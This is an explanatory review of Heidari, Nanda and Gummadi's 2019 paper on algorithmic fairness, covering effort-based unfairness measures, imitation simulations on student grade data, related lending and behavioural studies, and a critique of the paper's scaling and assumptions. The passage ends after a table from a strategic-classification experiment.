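# Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019) on the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies

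## What problem did the paper set out to solve?

*On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* is a paper on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated judgements of people treat social groups justly. Hoda Heidari of ETH Zürich wrote it with Vedant Nanda and Krishna Gummadi of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, and they presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Long Beach, California, in June 2019. Their main claim is that predictive models with similar scores on the usual tests of fairness can differ widely in how much harder one group must work than another to earn a better result. They add that when people respond to a model by imitating successful peers, the qualifications of whole groups may change. In their simulations, different models shifted the groups' qualifications in different directions.

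### How a predictive model judges people

A predictive model is a rule that uses facts about a person to guess an outcome that isn't yet known. In supervised learning, the standard method, an analyst starts with past cases. Each case pairs a list of features, x, with a true label, y, the outcome of interest. A learning algorithm then searches a family of candidate rules for the one, h, whose predictions, ŷ = h(x), come closest to the true labels.

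Heidari and colleagues work with records of school students, where the label is the student's final grade. In a linear model, the predicted grade is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the intercept. Training usually means choosing the weights that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual grades. The model can then predict the grade of a student who has not finished the year, and a school might use that prediction to award a scholarship. The student is then a decision subject, a person whom the algorithm scores, and benefits from a higher score.

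Some features, such as weekly study hours, are mutable, meaning that the person can change them, and others, such as age, are immutable. The authors sort the features in the student records into these two kinds because a person can respond to a poor prediction only by changing the mutable ones. The distinction is not always sharp in practice, since a student may be able to take extra lessons only if a parent can pay for them, but any discussion of effort requires some version of it.

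### Fairness at the moment of decision

Most fairness tests available in 2019 compared groups only at the time of the decision. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi call these tests "one-shot" or "static". Two such tests are enough to show the problem the authors saw.

Demographic parity requires the decision to be independent of group membership. For a yes-or-no decision Ŷ and two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, it reads

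Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Suppose 100 city applicants and 100 rural applicants apply to a college, and 60 of the city applicants and 30 of the rural applicants would pass the course. A college with perfect foresight would admit those 90, but this would violate demographic parity because the two groups would have different admission rates. If it admitted 45 from each group instead, it would have to reject at least 15 city applicants who would have passed and admit at least 15 rural applicants who would fail. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected to demographic parity for this reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

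They proposed equality of odds, which they call equalized odds. It compares only people with the same true outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The college would meet it by admitting, in each group, 80% of the applicants who would pass (48 city, 24 rural) and 10% of those who would fail (4 city, 7 rural). The perfect predictor now counts as fair. When the prediction is a number, such as a grade, a similar check compares across groups how far the predictions fall below the true labels, or how far they rise above them.

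An analyst can enforce such a requirement by adding it to training as a fairness constraint. Training then minimises prediction error only among rules that meet the requirement. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) does this for yes-or-no classifiers. It computes the covariance between group membership and each person's signed distance from the classifier's boundary, which is positive on the accepting side. Training must keep this covariance between −c and c. Reducing c towards zero brings the two groups' acceptance rates closer together, but may reduce accuracy.

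The constraint in the 2019 paper is of a different sort, and readers can easily miss this. It comes from Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, who put a floor under average welfare and do not compare groups. In their linear version, each person's benefit is ŷ − y + 1, so someone with an accurate prediction gets 1 and someone whom the model underrates gets less. Training solves

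minimise Σ(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)² subject to Σ(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ + 1)^α ≥ τn,

where θ holds the weights, n is the number of people and τ is the floor. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, which makes a gain count for more when it goes to a person who has little. Group membership appears nowhere. When the four authors tried this on data about crime in American communities, high floors worked mainly by raising the intercept, that is, by adding much the same amount to everyone's prediction. That closed the gap between groups in underprediction. It need not narrow the gap in their average predictions, because adding a constant to every score leaves that gap where it was. What the 2019 simulations test under the name of fairness, then, is closer to a more generous model than to a rule that makes groups equal.

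### Equal errors, unequal remedies

The college that satisfies equality of odds still rejects 12 city applicants and 6 rural applicants who would have passed, a fifth of the deserving applicants in each group. Suppose each of the 12 could have got in by studying one more hour a week, as most city applicants already do, while each of the 6 would have needed a summer course that hardly any rural applicant has ever taken. The two groups then have equal error rates but need different amounts of work to overturn an error, which is the first half of the objection Heidari and colleagues raise against static criteria.

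The difference cannot affect whether a model satisfies equality of odds, because that criterion depends only on the joint statistics of predictions, true outcomes and group membership. Two models with the same joint statistics either both satisfy it or both fail it, whatever features they use and whatever a refused applicant would have to change. Hardt, Price and Srebro call such criteria "oblivious", and demographic parity is another example. They chose this property deliberately, because outsiders often cannot inspect a model's features, and interpreting them takes subjective judgement or causal assumptions. They also considered incentives, arguing that equality of odds shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi ask instead about the incentives of the decision subject,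 which requires them to interpret the features.

The other half of the objection is about later effects. If a model makes it worthwhile for city applicants to study longer and for rural applicants to collect certificates, the two groups may eventually have different qualifications, even if they started out alike. The authors call this feature segregation. Comparing today's decisions cannot reveal it, because it has not happened yet. A few earlier papers had modelled the delayed effects of fairness constraints, and this one adds an account of how each individual chooses what to change.

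Such an account needs a way to compare the efforts of people who start from different places, which the authors took from economics. It also needs some idea of how people react to a judgement, which they took from psychology.

### Roemer: effort and circumstances

The Yale economist Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, treats a person's outcome as the product of circumstances, effort and policy. Circumstances are factors that the person can't control or that society does not wish to hold them responsible for, while effort is the actions for which society does hold them responsible. Equal opportunity means choosing the policy that makes outcomes depend, as far as possible, on effort alone. In one of Roemer's examples, the outcome is earning power, the circumstance is the parents' socio-economic status, effort is years of schooling, and policy is public spending per pupil. The state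 would spend more in poor neighbourhoods so that people with the same years of schooling would earn the same on average, whatever their parents' status.

But years of schooling depend on the parents, so this comparison still reflects differences in circumstances. Roemer's solution is the part that matters most for the 2019 paper. He measures effort by a person's rank among people with the same circumstances, a group he calls a type. If effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged type, an effort of 1.25 puts someone at the top of the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one. Roemer would say that the person from the disadvantaged type tried very hard and the person from the advantaged type did not.

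Heidari and Gummadi had already used this idea to examine static criteria. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018), they and two colleagues proved that equality of odds is a form of equality of opportunity if people with the same true label are equally accountable for it and deserve the same. (The weaker criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro named "equal opportunity" is unrelated to Roemer's work.) Ranking people within groups gives a different result. In an example from Heidari, Gummadi and their colleagues, Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men, so a policy of Roemer's kind gives Alice the same job prospects as Ben, and perhaps better ones than Bob.

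The 2019 paper applies ranks to changes by defining effort as how far a person must climb in their own group's ranking on each feature. Roemer admits that in his own applications, anything the analyst does not list as a circumstance counts as effort, including natural talent, so the method attributes too much to effort. The paper's measure has the same weakness because it corrects only for group. Two students of the same sex would face the same measured climb to the same hours of study, even if only one had a quiet room at home.

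### Bandura: learning from those who succeed

A ranking can be used to measure how hard a change is, but not to predict which change a person will attempt, so Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi turned to the work of the psychologist Albert Bandura. In *Social Learning Theory* (1971), Bandura argues that people learn most of their behaviour by example, because learning everything by trial and error would be slow and often dangerous. In his account, a learner has to notice what another person does, remember it, have the skills to reproduce it, and have a reason to do so. Reward can sharpen attention, but it isn't strictly necessary for learning and mainly affects whether people act on what they have learned. Bandura reports that when experimenters offered an incentive, people promptly acted on lessons they had not previously put into practice.

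According to Bandura's encyclopedia entry *Observational Learning*, the costs and benefits that people see others experience influence them as much as those they experience directly, and the successes of similar people are especially motivating. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi therefore assume that decision subjects copy people whom they see rewarded and with whom they identify. For example, a student with a poor predicted grade sees a classmate with a good one and takes up the habits of that classmate, who is the student's "social model".

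This requires little knowledge, since the student needs to see who did well but need not know how the algorithm works. It also leaves out much of Bandura's account. He stresses that the people we regularly associate with limit what we can observe, and that learners who lack the component skills will copy badly. In the simulation, each person's social model is determined by a formula, reward minus effort. Whether that is a good stand-in for admiration and friendship is an empirical question.

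### Improvement and gaming

People can also change the features a model uses without getting any better at the thing it predicts. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that the number of books in a home correlates with success at school. If a school used that number in admissions, parents could buy books that no one reads. They model this as a game in which an institution publishes a classifier and people who know it alter their features whenever doing so leaves them better off. The institution tries to classify people correctly by their original features. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, point out that guarding against gaming with a more cautious classifier can make it harder for honest people who deserve to pass. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents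 To Invest Effort Strategically?*, instead looked for decision rules that reward the kinds of effort an evaluator wants.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, later defined the distinction between gaming and improvement precisely. A response is gaming if it changes the prediction but not the true label, and improvement if it changes the true label for the better. They measure the improvement a classifier causes as the average true label after people respond, minus the average before. This improvement depends on the direction of cause. An employer who rewards writing open-source software gets better engineers if writing it makes people better at engineering, but only gets more open-source software if good engineers merely happen to write more of it.

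Heidari and colleagues want to know how a population's real qualifications change over the long run, so they study improvement and describe strategic classification as "orthogonal" to their work. An applicant who games a classifier by acquiring books and leaving them unread is no better qualified than before. They assume that the true label is a function of the features, so a student who acquires the features of a better student becomes a better student. Miller and colleagues call an assumption of this form the strongest possible causal model, and later researchers have loosened it. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people choose between manipulation, improvement and doing nothing, at costs that depend on their group. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating changes in qualification as certain or as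 independent of the classifier.

The student data give a reason to worry about the assumption. The weight that Heidari and colleagues report for extra school support is negative, most likely because schools give this support to students who are already struggling. A student who gave it up would get a higher predicted grade but probably learn less.

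## How does the paper measure unequal effort, and is the measure sound?

In *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, effort is the share of their own group that a person would have to overtake. Take a feature where more is better, such as weekly hours of study, and let Q_s(x) be the rank of the value x within group s, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A member of group s who moves from x to x′ makes an effort of

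max{0, Q_s(x′) − Q_s(x)}.

The zero means that moving down takes no effort. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi rank people within their own group, as Roemer does, to allow for differences in circumstances. Reaching ten hours of study can therefore count as more effort for a rural student than for a city student, if the rural student has to pass a larger share of their group to get there.

Other kinds of feature need small changes to the formula. When it is unclear which direction helps, as with extracurricular activities, the effort of a move either way is the absolute difference in rank. Switching between categories, such as marital statuses, takes a constant effort, and an impossible change, such as becoming younger, takes infinite effort. Total effort is the average over all K features. (The general formula also allows a fixed effort for making any change and a separate weight for each feature,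 but the authors set the weights to one.) Averaging counts effort twice when two features rise together, and the authors suggest that an analyst might then count only the larger of the two efforts.

Reward is the benefit after the change minus the benefit before it. In the paper's main illustrations, the benefit is the predicted grade, so the reward is the rise in that grade. Utility is reward minus effort.

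### Three ways to compare two groups

The paper uses these quantities to define three measures of effort unfairness, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the only change anyone can make is to study ten hours a week, which brings a reward of 0.3. This would move a typical member of group A from rank 0.40 to 0.60, an effort of 0.20, and a typical member of group B from 0.50 to 0.95, an effort of 0.45.

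Bounded-effort unfairness sets an effort allowance, δ, and compares the average reward that each group can obtain within it. At δ = 0.25, group A gains 0.3 and group B gains nothing, so the gap is 0.3. The gap is zero at δ = 0.5, where both gain 0.3, and at δ = 0.1, where neither can gain anything. The idea of an allowance comes from work in behavioural economics on bounded willpower, which holds that one can expect only so much effort from people.

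Threshold-reward unfairness instead fixes the reward and compares the least effort each group needs, on average, to reach it. For a reward of 0.3, group A needs an average effort of 0.20 and group B needs 0.45, a gap of 0.25. This measure draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who saw fairness as equality in people's ability to reach valuable states.

Effort-reward unfairness compares the highest average utility that each group can attain. A gains 0.3 − 0.20 = 0.10 by making the change. B would lose 0.15, so B doesn't make it and has a utility of zero. The gap is therefore 0.10. The authors introduced this version because it doesn't require choosing a δ. But the gap doesn't reflect how far out of reach the change is for B. It would still be 0.10 if B would lose only 0.01.

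Formally, each definition ranges over every possible set of features. In practice, the authors search only among people in the data set, so every option is a combination of features that somebody already has.

### Men and women in the student records

The data describe each of 649 students at two Portuguese secondary schools with 32 features, and the task is to predict a student's final grade in Portuguese, from 0 to 20. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi kept 23 of these features, namely sex and those that a student could change in at least one direction. If they had kept the other immutable features, some students would have had no one to imitate, because the dataset is so small. They used 454 students for training and 195 for testing.

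They trained an ordinary linear regression, a decision tree and a small neural network with a single hidden layer of 100 units. The decision tree sorts students into groups through up to five successive splits and predicts the same grade for everyone in a group.

For each model, Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi plotted the average reward available to men and to women as the effort allowance grows. Some models favoured men and others women, and the models' fairness ranking depended on the allowance. They also plotted the effort needed for a given reward. More strangely, the same linear model was then unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair, depending on the reward chosen.

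Such a reversal can occur even when the calculation is correct. Suppose that gaining one grade point takes an effort of 0.1 for women and 0.2 for men, while gaining three takes 0.5 for women and 0.4 for men. Women then need less effort than men for the small improvement but more for the large one. If an auditor reports a single threshold, the choice of threshold determines which sex appears to be at a disadvantage, so the whole curve is more informative than any one point on it.

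The authors also compare effort-reward unfairness with older measures, including the gaps between the sexes in average overprediction and underprediction. The three models ranked in a different order on the new measure, and none of the older ones fully captured the disparity in effort. According to the instructions for the authors' code (Nanda, Heidari and Gummadi, in *effort_reward_fairness*), this comparison used the test students, whereas the two plots of effort and reward used the training students. The comparison included only 195 people, so chance could account for some of the reordering.

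### Ranks against grade points

Subtracting effort from reward makes sense only if the two are on a common scale. In the printed formulas, effort is an average of ranks between 0 and 1, while reward is in grade points out of 20. The paper describes no rescaling, and it reports an average prediction of 11.94, which suggests that the predictions stayed in grade points.

If so, the effort required can hardly deter anyone. With 23 features, moving from the bottom to the top of the ranking on one of them takes an effort of 1/23, or about 0.04, so the change is worthwhile if it raises the predicted grade by a twentieth of a point. Even moving from bottom to top on every ranked feature would take an effort of only 1, so a gain of more than one grade point would always make it worthwhile, unless there were also a large fixed effort. These figures would change if the published code includes a rescaling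 step, so anyone who wants to rely on the effort-reward results should check for one first.

The choice of scale can also change the measured gap, even if nothing about the students changes. In the example above, suppose the reward of 0.3 is in grade points out of 20. If the school marked out of 100, the same improvement would be worth 1.5. A's utility would be 1.30 and B's 1.05, so both would make the change, and the gap would be 0.25 instead of 0.10. If the school marked from 0 to 1, the improvement would be worth 0.015, neither would make the change, and the gap would be zero.

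When grade points swamp effort, effort-reward unfairness also starts to resemble an older measure. Suppose that the model uses only changeable features and that everyone's best option is to copy the student with the highest predicted grade. The average utility of a group is then that top grade, minus the group's average prediction, minus its average effort. Subtract one group's figure from the other's and the top grade cancels:

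gap = (difference in average predictions) + (difference in average effort).

Demographic parity, in its numerical form, already measures the difference in average predictions. The difference in average effort is new, but it is likely to be small on the printed scale.

Bounded-effort and threshold-reward unfairness avoid this problem because they compare rewards with rewards and efforts with efforts. Changing the grading scale from 20 points to 100 multiplies the gap in rewards by five and leaves the gap in effort unchanged, provided the analyst also converts the threshold. Effort-reward unfairness does not require a threshold, but it does require an exchange rate between effort and grades, which the paper sets at one without defending the choice.

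### When a rare achievement looks cheap

The authors intend a change to count as hard if few people in the group have ever managed it. Their measure is the share of the group that a person overtakes, which does not always rate such a change as hard. If the top 5% of a group study between 10 and 40 hours a week, going from 10 hours to 40 counts as an effort of at most 0.05, because at most 5% of the group is left to overtake.

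The problem is worse for features with only two values, which make up 10 of the 23. The paper's example of an unequal burden is a move from a public school to a private one. Suppose that 10% of rural students and 40% of city students attend private schools. If a student's rank is the share of the group at or below their value, a rural student at a public school has rank 0.90 and a city student 0.60. Moving to a private school raises either student's rank to 1. The effort is therefore 0.10 for the rural student and 0.40 for the city student, the reverse of what the authors intend. If the rank is instead the share strictly below, the efforts are 0.90 and 0.60, as intended.

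The definition does not specify which rule applies. Treating such a feature as a category does not help, because every switch then requires the same constant effort from both groups, and the difference in burden disappears. These are faults in the formula, and a better way of counting ties would partly fix them. They do not undermine the idea that the same change can be harder for one group.

### Effort already made

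A more basic objection is that the paper measures the wrong kind of effort. In *Effort-aware Fairness*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider two people with identical CVs, one of whom had to work much harder for theirs. The 2019 measure uses a snapshot of a population to estimate what a person would have to do next. Nguyen and colleagues argue that effort should mean what someone has already done, and that its size should not depend on the predictive model.

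Their alternative models effort on force in Newton's second law, which is mass times acceleration. They replace mass with disadvantages beyond a person's control, such as childhood poverty, and acceleration with the change in a yearly record. They apply the law to cumulative income, so a household whose income goes from $60,000 to $90,000 to $100,000 has a positive acceleration, because its cumulative income grew by $90,000 in the second year and by $100,000 in the third. A model is then fair between groups if people who have made the same effort get the same predictions, regardless of group.

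To test whether this matches ordinary judgement, they ran a pre-registered experiment with 149 people. Each participant saw four-year records of either arrests or household income and compared one case with four others, which shared its trend, its total, both or neither. Participants rated how different the cases were in trend, in total and overall, and assigned the risk scores they considered fair.

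Differences in trend correlated more strongly with overall differences than differences in total did. The correlations were 0.71 for trend and 0.50 for total with arrests, and 0.79 and 0.65 with income. They were lower for the risk scores, at 0.42 and 0.21 for one and 0.50 and 0.25 for the other, but trend again had the stronger correlation.

So people care about direction as well as level when they judge who is alike, but this falls well short of showing that they care about effort as Nguyen and colleagues define it. The participants gave their overall ratings just after rating the trends, so they may still have had trends in mind. They judged how similar the records were, not how hard anyone had tried, and an income can rise because of a lucky promotion. They also did not compare past effort with the work a person would need to do next, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one over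 the other.

Measuring what a student has overcome helps in judging what the student deserves, but it doesn't help a rejected student decide what to do now, or help a school see which of two models makes it easier for rejected students to be accepted later. Those decisions require a measure that depends on the model, because the model determines which changes are rewarded. The 2019 approach also needs only one record per person, while the other approach needs several years of records.

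Equal improvability, which Guldogan and colleagues proposed in 2023, is closely related to bounded-effort unfairness. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, equal improvability caps effort and requires the best attainable rate of favourable outcomes to be equal across groups. It therefore measures how many people can get a favourable outcome, whereas bounded-effort unfairness measures how far their scores can rise on average.

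### Rejected mortgage applicants

The student records are a small test of whether static criteria miss unequal effort, and Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) provide a larger one in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*. They linked two sets of American mortgage records to obtain 9,195 loans made in 2018, 3,794 of them to women. They use logistic regression to predict each borrower's chance of repaying, and count as rejected anyone whose predicted chance is below one half. They measure effort as the shortest weighted distance from a rejected person's features to the approval boundary. This is similar to threshold-reward unfairness, with approval as the reward, but it uses one scale for both sexes instead of ranks within groups.

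Fang and colleagues trained models to meet three static criteria: equal approval rates, equal error rates, and equal precision, which means that approved women and approved men are equally likely to repay. They report that under all three, rejected women still needed more effort than rejected men to win approval. They measured the gap with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, at any level of effort, between the shares of rejected women and rejected men who could win approval with that much effort or less.

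| Model | Separation between the sexes, mean of five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness criterion | 0.126 | 0.095 |
| Equal approval rates | 0.125 | 0.093 |
| Equal error rates | 0.097 | 0.059 |
| Equal precision | 0.130 | 0.100 |

A value of 0.125 means that the two shares differ by up to 12.5 percentage points. The criteria made little difference to the statistic, as Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi would expect, but its spread across runs is nearly as large as the averages. The statistic can't be negative, so it is above zero even for two random samples from the same population. It also doesn't show which sex is worse off, and the authors rely on plots of the effort distributions for that. The test of equal approval rates was also easy, since the unconstrained model already approved women and men at almost identical rates.

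Everyone in the data had received a loan. The "rejected" are borrowers whom the model would have turned down, and real refused applicants may differ from them. The authors also caution that an effort gap is not in itself evidence of unfair treatment, because one group may be further from approval for reasons relevant to repayment. In this sample, women and men had nearly the same default rates and credit scores, although the women's average income was about a third lower.

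Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi propose testing how much of the gap a lender can remove without losing accuracy. They trained the model with a penalty on the difference in average effort. At the largest penalty they tried, the difference fell by 60%, while the probability that the model ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter fell only from 0.724 to 0.722. Another version accounts for the way changing one feature changes others, as when a higher income lowers the ratio of debt to income. It removed 91% of the difference at the smallest penalty, but the same probability fell to 0.669 and expected losses per approved loan rose by about a fifth.

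## What happens to the groups when people imitate successful peers?

In the simulation in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, each student considers every other student in the training data and picks the one whose qualifications would bring the most utility. In symbols, student i picks the student j with the largest value of

h(xⱼ) − h(xᵢ) − E(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where h gives the predicted grade and E is the effort of moving from i's features to j's. If this value is positive, i takes on all of j's mutable features. Otherwise i changes nothing. The records that result make up the impacted population, which Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi compare with the original one.

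Students would need to know a lot to choose this well. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi reply that an explanation of the decision could tell each student which change would help most. That would work, but a student who follows such advice is no longer learning from a peer, so Bandura's theory lends less support to this version of the rule. They also accept that people might choose differently, for instance by seeking the largest reward within a limit on effort, and say they chose utility mainly to make the illustration easier.

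### Who can copy whom

The authors argue that people won't imitate those they don't identify with, because copying someone from another group takes too much effort to be worthwhile. In the student data, the barrier must be sex, since changing it would take infinite effort. Students can therefore copy only others of their own sex.

This holds only if the code includes sex when it adds up effort. Nanda and colleagues don't make this clear in the instructions they published with the code, and they warn that one file in particular still needs careful checking. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi dropped the other immutable features because some students would otherwise have had no one to imitate. This suggests that the code does include sex, since students could lack someone to imitate only if they had to share an immutable feature with the person they copied.

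The rule also limits how "long-term" the simulation can be. Suppose i copies j, and ask whether j would gain by copying some third student, k. Going straight from i to k never takes more effort than going by way of j:

E(xᵢ, xₖ) ≤ E(xᵢ, xⱼ) + E(xⱼ, xₖ).

So if j could gain by copying k, i would have done better to copy k than j. Since i chose j, there is no such k. Anyone whom others copy therefore doesn't change, and their imitators finish changing in one step. A second round would change nothing unless somebody recalculated the rankings or retrained the predictive model. Both would happen in a school that kept using the model, but the code's instructions describe only one round of responses, with no retraining.

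The rule may also lead whole groups to imitate a handful of people. If one grade point outweighs any possible effort, as it does on the printed scale, no student will copy someone whose predicted grade is more than a point below the best within reach. Hundreds of students would then take on the qualifications of a few high scorers of their own sex. A small change in the model's weights could put a different student at the top and change whom they all copy.

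### From neighbourhoods to qualifications

To compare the two populations, Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi borrowed from research on residential segregation, the degree to which groups live apart in a city. They adapted three of the five dimensions of segregation that the sociologists Massey and Denton distinguished in 1988. The data set does not include students' addresses, so each measure needed a substitute for the neighbourhood.

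| Measure | In a city | Among the students |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness | Does every neighbourhood have the same mix of groups as the whole city? | The same question, with neighbourhoods drawn around "focal points", the sets of mutable features that at least one student copies. Each student belongs to the nearest one. |
| Centralization | What share of the minority lives near the centre? | What share of women have above-average predicted grades? |
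| Clustering | Do the areas where the minority lives adjoin one another? | Do women have qualifications close to those of other women? Each student counts as a neighbourhood. |

For evenness the authors used the Atkinson index, which Heidari and colleagues had applied in 2018 to inequality in the benefits that people get from a model. Here it measures inequality in the number of men per woman, from one woman's neighbourhood to another's. Let rᵢ be that ratio in the neighbourhood of woman i, μ the ratio in the whole population, and n the number of women. Then

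A = 1 − (1/μ) · [(1/n) Σ rᵢ^(1−β)]^(1/(1−β)),

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose that 60 women and 40 men gather around two focal points, one with 30 women and 30 men and the other with 30 women and 10 men. With β = 0.5, the index is about 0.07. It would be 0 if each focal point had 30 women and 20 men, and 1 if no woman shared a neighbourhood with a man.

Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi wanted measures that do not depend on the model, because a school may replace its model while the effects on students last. Of the three measures, only clustering is independent of the model. A focal point exists only because a particular model made somebody worth copying, and centralization counts predictions. Centralization also means something different in a school than in a city. The researchers note that the central areas of most American cities were in decline, whereas an above-average predicted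 grade is good news. If the cut-off stays at the original average, centralization will rise whenever women's predicted grades do, even if men's rise just as much.

Segregation in this sense need not be unfair. One group may choose to specialise in sciences and the other in languages, for example, and their different qualifications may serve them equally well. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi measure segregation as a warning sign, because complaints of unfairness seldom arise when two groups are fully mixed in both features and outcomes. By their own account of effort, though, there could still be an injustice in a well-mixed population if one group had to work much harder to get there.

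They computed the three measures for the linear model, the decision tree and the neural network, before and after imitation. They plot the results and draw one general conclusion, that imitation can change segregation in "counter-intuitive ways". This is less surprising given that people imitate others of their own sex. If women become more like the highest-scoring women and men more like the highest-scoring men, the sexes will grow more or less alike depending on how similar those women are to those men. Each model may also give the highest scores to different people.

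### Raising the welfare floor

To test fairness constraints, the authors trained linear regressions with the 2018 constraint, which sets a floor under average welfare. In the long run, a low floor significantly reduced clustering among women, but higher floors left women more clustered than in the original population. Evenness hardly changed at any floor. The authors do not discuss centralization here, although the code produces a plot of it for the constrained models.

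The flat result for evenness may come from how the neighbourhoods are drawn. If nearly every student moves to a focal point and copies only their own sex, most neighbourhoods will contain only one sex, whatever the floor is. The index would then stay near its maximum, and we could learn little about the constraint from a flat line.

Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi attribute the reversal in clustering to two opposing forces. A more generous model gives some members of a disadvantaged group a good result without any change on their part, so they have less reason to improve. But they also become examples for others in the group, who may have had nobody within reach to imitate.

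In an invented example, a school gives a scholarship to anyone who scores 12. Clara scores 13, Marta 11 and Joana 9, and each would make an effort of up to 0.4 to get the scholarship. Copying Clara takes Marta an effort of 0.3, so she does it. It would take Joana 0.5, so she doesn't, and the three end up with scores of 13, 13 and 9. If the school lowers the bar to 11, Marta already qualifies and no longer needs to copy Clara, but Joana can now qualify by copying Marta, which takes an effort of 0.2. The scores become 13, 11 and 11, with the same average as before. The lower bar would reduce the average in a group with more students like Marta and raise it in a group with more like Joana.

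Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi conclude that only a simulation on the data set at hand can show which force is stronger. Economic models of affirmative action contain the same tension. Heidari et al. add that it may be better to act before anyone is judged, by making qualifications easier for the disadvantaged group to obtain, but they leave analyzing this to later work.

This explanation fits a scholarship better than it fits Heidari and colleagues' own experiment. In a linear regression, adding three points to everyone's predicted grade leaves every difference h(xⱼ) − h(xᵢ) unchanged, so nobody gains or loses a reason to copy anyone. The impacted population then has the same qualifications as it would without the added points. In their experiment on the crime data, high floors worked mainly by adding a constant. If they worked that way on the student data too, neither force can explain the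 extra clustering.

The more likely cause is a change in the weights on particular features, which would change who is worth copying. In the 2018 tests on the COMPAS data, a set of records about criminal defendants, the weight on being male went from negative to positive as the floor rose. A cap on predictions at the top grade of 20 could also matter, because students at the cap could gain nothing more. Publishing the weights at each floor would help a lot in identifying the cause.

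The constraint also has a problem of scale, because the benefit ŷ − y + 1 is negative for any student whose grade the model underpredicts by more than one point. Raising a negative number to a fractional power gives no real result, so grades out of 20 need rescaling, or a different benefit function, before the constraint makes sense. If Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi rescaled the grades that students respond to, they also changed how much grades count relative to effort, and therefore who copies whom.

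They computed all these results with women as the "minority/protected group", but women are the majority, at 383 of the 649 students (59%). The formulas also work for a majority, but the account of two forces needs a disadvantaged group. It is not clear that this data set has one, since even the direction of the linear model's effort unfairness depended on the reward chosen.

The simulation uses a training set of 454 students, and Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi report no margin of error for the segregation results. With so few students, and perhaps only a handful of them worth copying, the rise in clustering could depend on two or three individuals. Rerunning the simulation on random resamples of the students would test this with little effort.

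### Do people behave like this?

The authors call their rule a reasonable approximation of some aspects of behaviour and ask for experiments with human subjects to test it. Three experiments are relevant to parts of it, but none tests the full model, in which people put effort into changing themselves to copy a rewarded member of their own group.

*Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2005), a working paper published in a journal in 2007, most closely matches the idea of copying whoever does best. In its experiment, 162 people in Bonn played a market game for 60 rounds in randomly matched groups of three. Each player chose one of five actions without knowing how actions led to payoffs. After each round, some players saw what their two competitors had done and earned. Others saw the same information for two people with the same role in other groups, and the rest saw both.

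Apesteguia and colleagues counted a choice as consistent with "imitate the best" if the player either chose the most successful action they could see or stuck with their own. They report that 58.3% of choices fitted, against 34.6% for simulated random play. The paper's breakdown gives about 54%, which is still far above chance. But only about 37% of choices were the most successful action players could see. In another third or so, players tried something they had not seen anyone do in the previous round, which the 2019 simulation does not allow. About a tenth of players followed the rule in more than 80% of their choices, while others followed it no more often than random play would.

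Players in the experiment were more likely to copy the best action the further its payoff exceeded their own. This supports making imitation depend on reward in the simulation. They also imitated more when they could see their competitors than when they could see people in their own role. That fits poorly with the simulation's assumption that people copy only those like themselves, although a role in this game was an arbitrary label and meant much less than a person's sex. Copying took no effort, so the experiment didn't test how effort deters people.

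Copying others can help people even when it gives them no new information. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants guessed whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. The split was always six to four, and each person saw one random draw per round for 20 rounds. In one version, the eight members of a group saw all the draws. In another, they also saw everyone's past guesses. Although these guesses added no information beyond the draws, correct answers were about 5% more common among people who saw the guesses.

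The 606 participants, spread over six versions of the game, relied on others mainly when their own evidence was weak. When the tally of red and green was close, people who saw only the draws chose the majority colour 73% of the time, compared with 79% for people who also saw others' guesses. In a version closer to a student's position, people saw others' guesses but not their draws, and still learned faster than people on their own. A student who doesn't know how a model works also has weak evidence, so might plausibly look to classmates. But the participants never learned who had been rewarded, so they could follow the crowd, whereas each student in the simulation imitates one successful person.

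The simulation also assumes that people choose the best available change. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers asked 100 people online to advise a family member who was applying to college. An AI system would predict the outcome from either two or four features, such as a résumé and a cover letter, and a bar chart accurately showed each feature's weight. Participants had ten hours to divide among the features. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each hour after that by 1.

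| Features | Weights | Participants who found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 21 of 27 |
| Four | Similar | 14 of 25 |
| Two | Unequal | 5 of 24 |
| Four | Unequal | 1 of 24 |

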